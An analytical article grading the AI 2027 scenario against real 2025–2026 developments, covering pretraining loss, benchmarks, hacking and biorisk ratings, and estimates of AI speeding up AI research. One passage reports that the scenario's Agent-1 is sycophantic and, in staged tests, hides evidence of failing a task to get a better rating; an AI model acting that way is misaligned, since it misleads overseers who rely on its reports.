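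Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The calculation repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a probability of one quarter contributes 1.39, so a lower average means better predictions.

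OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

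The slow improvement in loss is consistent with the authors' grade, at least for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and OpenAI did not match its loss until GPT-5.5. The models OpenAI released in 2025 after GPT-4.5 therefore show no sign of a giant pre-training run.

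The steep stretch is harder to interpret because loss can't be converted into FLOP. A company can lower loss with more compute, but also with better algorithms or data. GPT-5.5 may have matched GPT-4.5 with much less compute, thanks to a year of improvements. The mix of training text also matters, since a model trained on more code should do better on a test made of code. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

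Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's curve in December. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Under Dean's even split between the two stages, loss would not reflect half of Agent-1's compute.

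There are smaller doubts about the measurement. The test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

One explanation of the bend involves bigger runs. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud around March 2026. In gw's account, this let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and, over the next five or six months, use its previously idle chip advantage in a few successively larger runs. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. If gw is right, OpenAI began its scale-up at about the time Dean forecast that Agent-1 would be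 finished.

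## Did real models do what Agent-1 was said to do, and how did the authors grade themselves?

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-1 as good at many things but "great at helping with AI research". OpenBrain has a large codebase to train the model on, and a computer can check automatically whether code works. The training that teaches Agent-1 to write programs and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. It has enough knowledge to help terrorists design biological weapons, though OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse.

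OpenBrain also trains Agent-1 on a written specification, or Spec, which combines a few vague goals with a long list of dos and don'ts. Agent-1 is still often sycophantic, meaning it tells researchers what they want to hear. In a few staged tests, it hides evidence that it failed at a task, in order to get a better rating.

The scenario attaches numbers to the model for early 2026, when OpenBrain releases it:

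| Measure | What it measures | Agent-1 | Human equivalent in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Basic tasks on a computer | 80% | Skilled non-expert |
| Cybench | Hacking tasks | 85% | Top professional team, on tasks that take it four hours |
| RE-Bench | Well-defined AI research engineering | 1.3 | Top experts given eight hours |
| AI R&D progress multiplier | Speed of algorithmic progress with AI help, relative to without | 1.5 | n/a |

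With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would have in six weeks without AI. The human level on OSWorld is a little uncertain, since an earlier footnote puts a typical skilled non-expert at 70%.

### Hacking, bioweapons and behavior

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that real models were helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. The models seemed very good at helping human hackers, though it was unclear how well they could hack on their own. Two months later, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking ability. AI 2027's forecast of Agent-1's hacking skill was therefore good, and at most a few months early.

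The evidence on biological weapons comes from the companies' own risk ratings. OpenAI had raised its biological capability rating to High, and Anthropic had moved its models to ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. These ratings are precautions, so they don't show that any model has given a terrorist useful help.

The authors take little credit for the Spec, because companies were already training models this way when AI 2027 came out. They did not separately grade their predictions about sycophancy or the staged tests. They reconsidered their claim that real-world use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A possible counterexample came in 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecast excluded behavior that users had deliberately provoked, but users provoked only some of Grok's behavior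 in this incident.

Mythos may have been better than Agent-1 at long tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-1 to a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management, and they expected it to fail at simple long tasks such as beating an unfamiliar video game. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that in METR's tests Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, though METR warned that measurements at that length are noisy. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had estimated from Mythos's other scores that it would succeed half the time on tasks of around 40 hours, but METR's longest task took only 30. METR's tasks were mostly software and research, so a model could do well on them and still be bad at new video games.

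### How much did AI speed up research?

The multiplier of 1.5 is harder to check than a test score, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without AI. METR ran a narrower randomized trial of how early-2025 coding tools affected experienced open-source developers. It randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on, and those tasks took longer than the others.

METR's follow-up study (2026) found that newer tools gave developers a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was probably too low. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work much faster. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer very informative. METR now considers the method unreliable.

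Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In a survey that AI Futures Project cites, the median respondent said AI had doubled their coding speed. According to a comment passed on by the forum user wunan, the mean was above 3x and the respondents were heavy users. After Mythos arrived, another internal survey gave an average of 4x.

There are good reasons to discount these answers. Someone replying to wunan pointed out that the developers in METR's trial had also tended to overestimate how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

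Even an accurate figure for coding would overstate the effect on research. Researchers also choose what to try, run experiments and interpret the results, and faster coding doesn't give them more chips to run experiments on. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rows below give a rough estimate of the effect on research using a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula in which output scales with the square root of an input that accounts for half of it.

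| Quantity | Assumption | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Anthropic's count | 8x |
| Researchers' total work | Half of it used to be coding | 2.8x |
| Algorithmic progress | Labor and experiments matter equally | 1.7x |
| Overall AI progress | Algorithms supply half to two-thirds of it, and growth in training compute the rest | About 1.4x |

Agent-1's 1.5 multiplier measures algorithmic progress, so the comparable figure is 1.7x. But Anthropic itself says 8x is almost certainly an overstatement, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the real gain in code is 4x, and algorithmic progress speeds up by only 1.4x. The same calculation turns the earlier survey's 2x into 1.2x.

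These estimates suggest that real models fell short of Agent-1's multiplier at the start of 2026 and came close to it by the middle of the year. The authors' later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. It includes a case in which AI had sped up overall progress by 1.2x in May 2026, which implies an algorithmic multiplier of 1.3 to 1.4 under the table's assumptions.

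### The grades of February 2026

AI Futures Project scores each numerical prediction by its pace of progress, which is 1x if events move as fast as in the scenario and 0.5x if they move half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, and the authors scored the prediction at 44%.

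Their overall figure was about 65%. These were the main results apart from compute, which was mostly on pace:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
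| Speedup of AI research | n/a | 17% of the scenario's pace |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% at the time of publication to 85% by mid-2025. It had reached 74.5% by then, and at the end of the year it was still below the forecast, at 81%.

The 17% score for the speedup of research reflects a starting estimate that was too high more than slow growth afterward. In early 2025 the authors believed AI was already speeding up research noticeably, but they later decided they had been wrong. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for April. This was still an error on the subject that matters most to the story, because almost everything in AI 2027 after 2026 follows from AI speeding up its own development.

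The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast a reader uses. This horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes four times out of five. It grew at 1.04x the pace of a central run of the authors' timelines model, but at 0.66x the pace of the graph they published in April 2025, which contained an error and showed a faster rise.

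The overall score also depends on the averaging method. The mean of 75% and the median of 84% across individual predictions both give compute almost half the weight, because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute. If those seven had averaged exactly 1x, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to produce a mean of 75%.

AI Futures Project preferred to weight the categories equally, which lowers the score to between 58% and 66%. It preferred this because it is mostly uncertain about how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, and it can track capabilities directly. This is a sensible choice for anyone using the score to predict when AI will automate research.

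AI 2027 places the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Can the authors grade themselves?

The authors chose the predictions, the categories and the averaging method. They also estimated some of the outcomes, including the research speedup, which no one can measure directly. Their verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace is even less rigorous. One reader objected that they had put the leading American company 0 to 2 months ahead without naming it, which makes the claim hard to check.

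Outside reviewers haven't been harsher, though. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from the autumn of 2025, estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August "essentially realized" by the end of September. Five months of the scenario therefore took six months, a pace of about 83%. But that estimate is too generous, because the top score on SWE-bench Verified hadn't reached 85% by then or even by December.

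Respondents to a forecasting survey run at the start of 2025 also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI wrote up the results with AI Futures Project, so this comparison is not fully independent either.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wide range of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. AI 2027 also overestimated it, but by less than its score of 65% might suggest if read as an exam mark.

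### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The authors became more confident in the scenario's pace during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In July the authors added a note to AI Futures Project's February review that raised the score from 65% to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

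Part of the increase may come from a change in what the authors counted. The August version left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and it scored public and internal research speedups separately.

In the largest revision, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7x, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a probability of under 4% for a speedup that large by November.

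The new figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

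METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72, which is one way to arrive at the authors' 1.7x. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but thought that other causes had probably helped in late 2025.

This describes overall progress, so it implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and experiments matter equally, researchers' labor must then speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report 12x with the company's internal models.

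Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a smaller labor speedup, 5x, would be enough to double overall progress. It estimates that the AI Futures Project model implies a figure of about 8x.

METR's estimate has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the finding covers "well-specified tasks" that a computer can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

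The result also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. The result depends on models that outsiders can't test, too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

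METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x, a range that could put reality either ahead of AI 2027 or behind it. The scenario has AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 1.9x at the end of 2026. On the assumptions used above, the authors' 1.7x for overall progress corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of between 2 and 2.4, which is ahead of schedule. If overall acceleration is only 1.3x and AI still accounts for 80% of it, the multiplier is between 1.4 and 1.5, about where the scenario put OpenBrain in early 2026. Reality would then be more than half a year behind.
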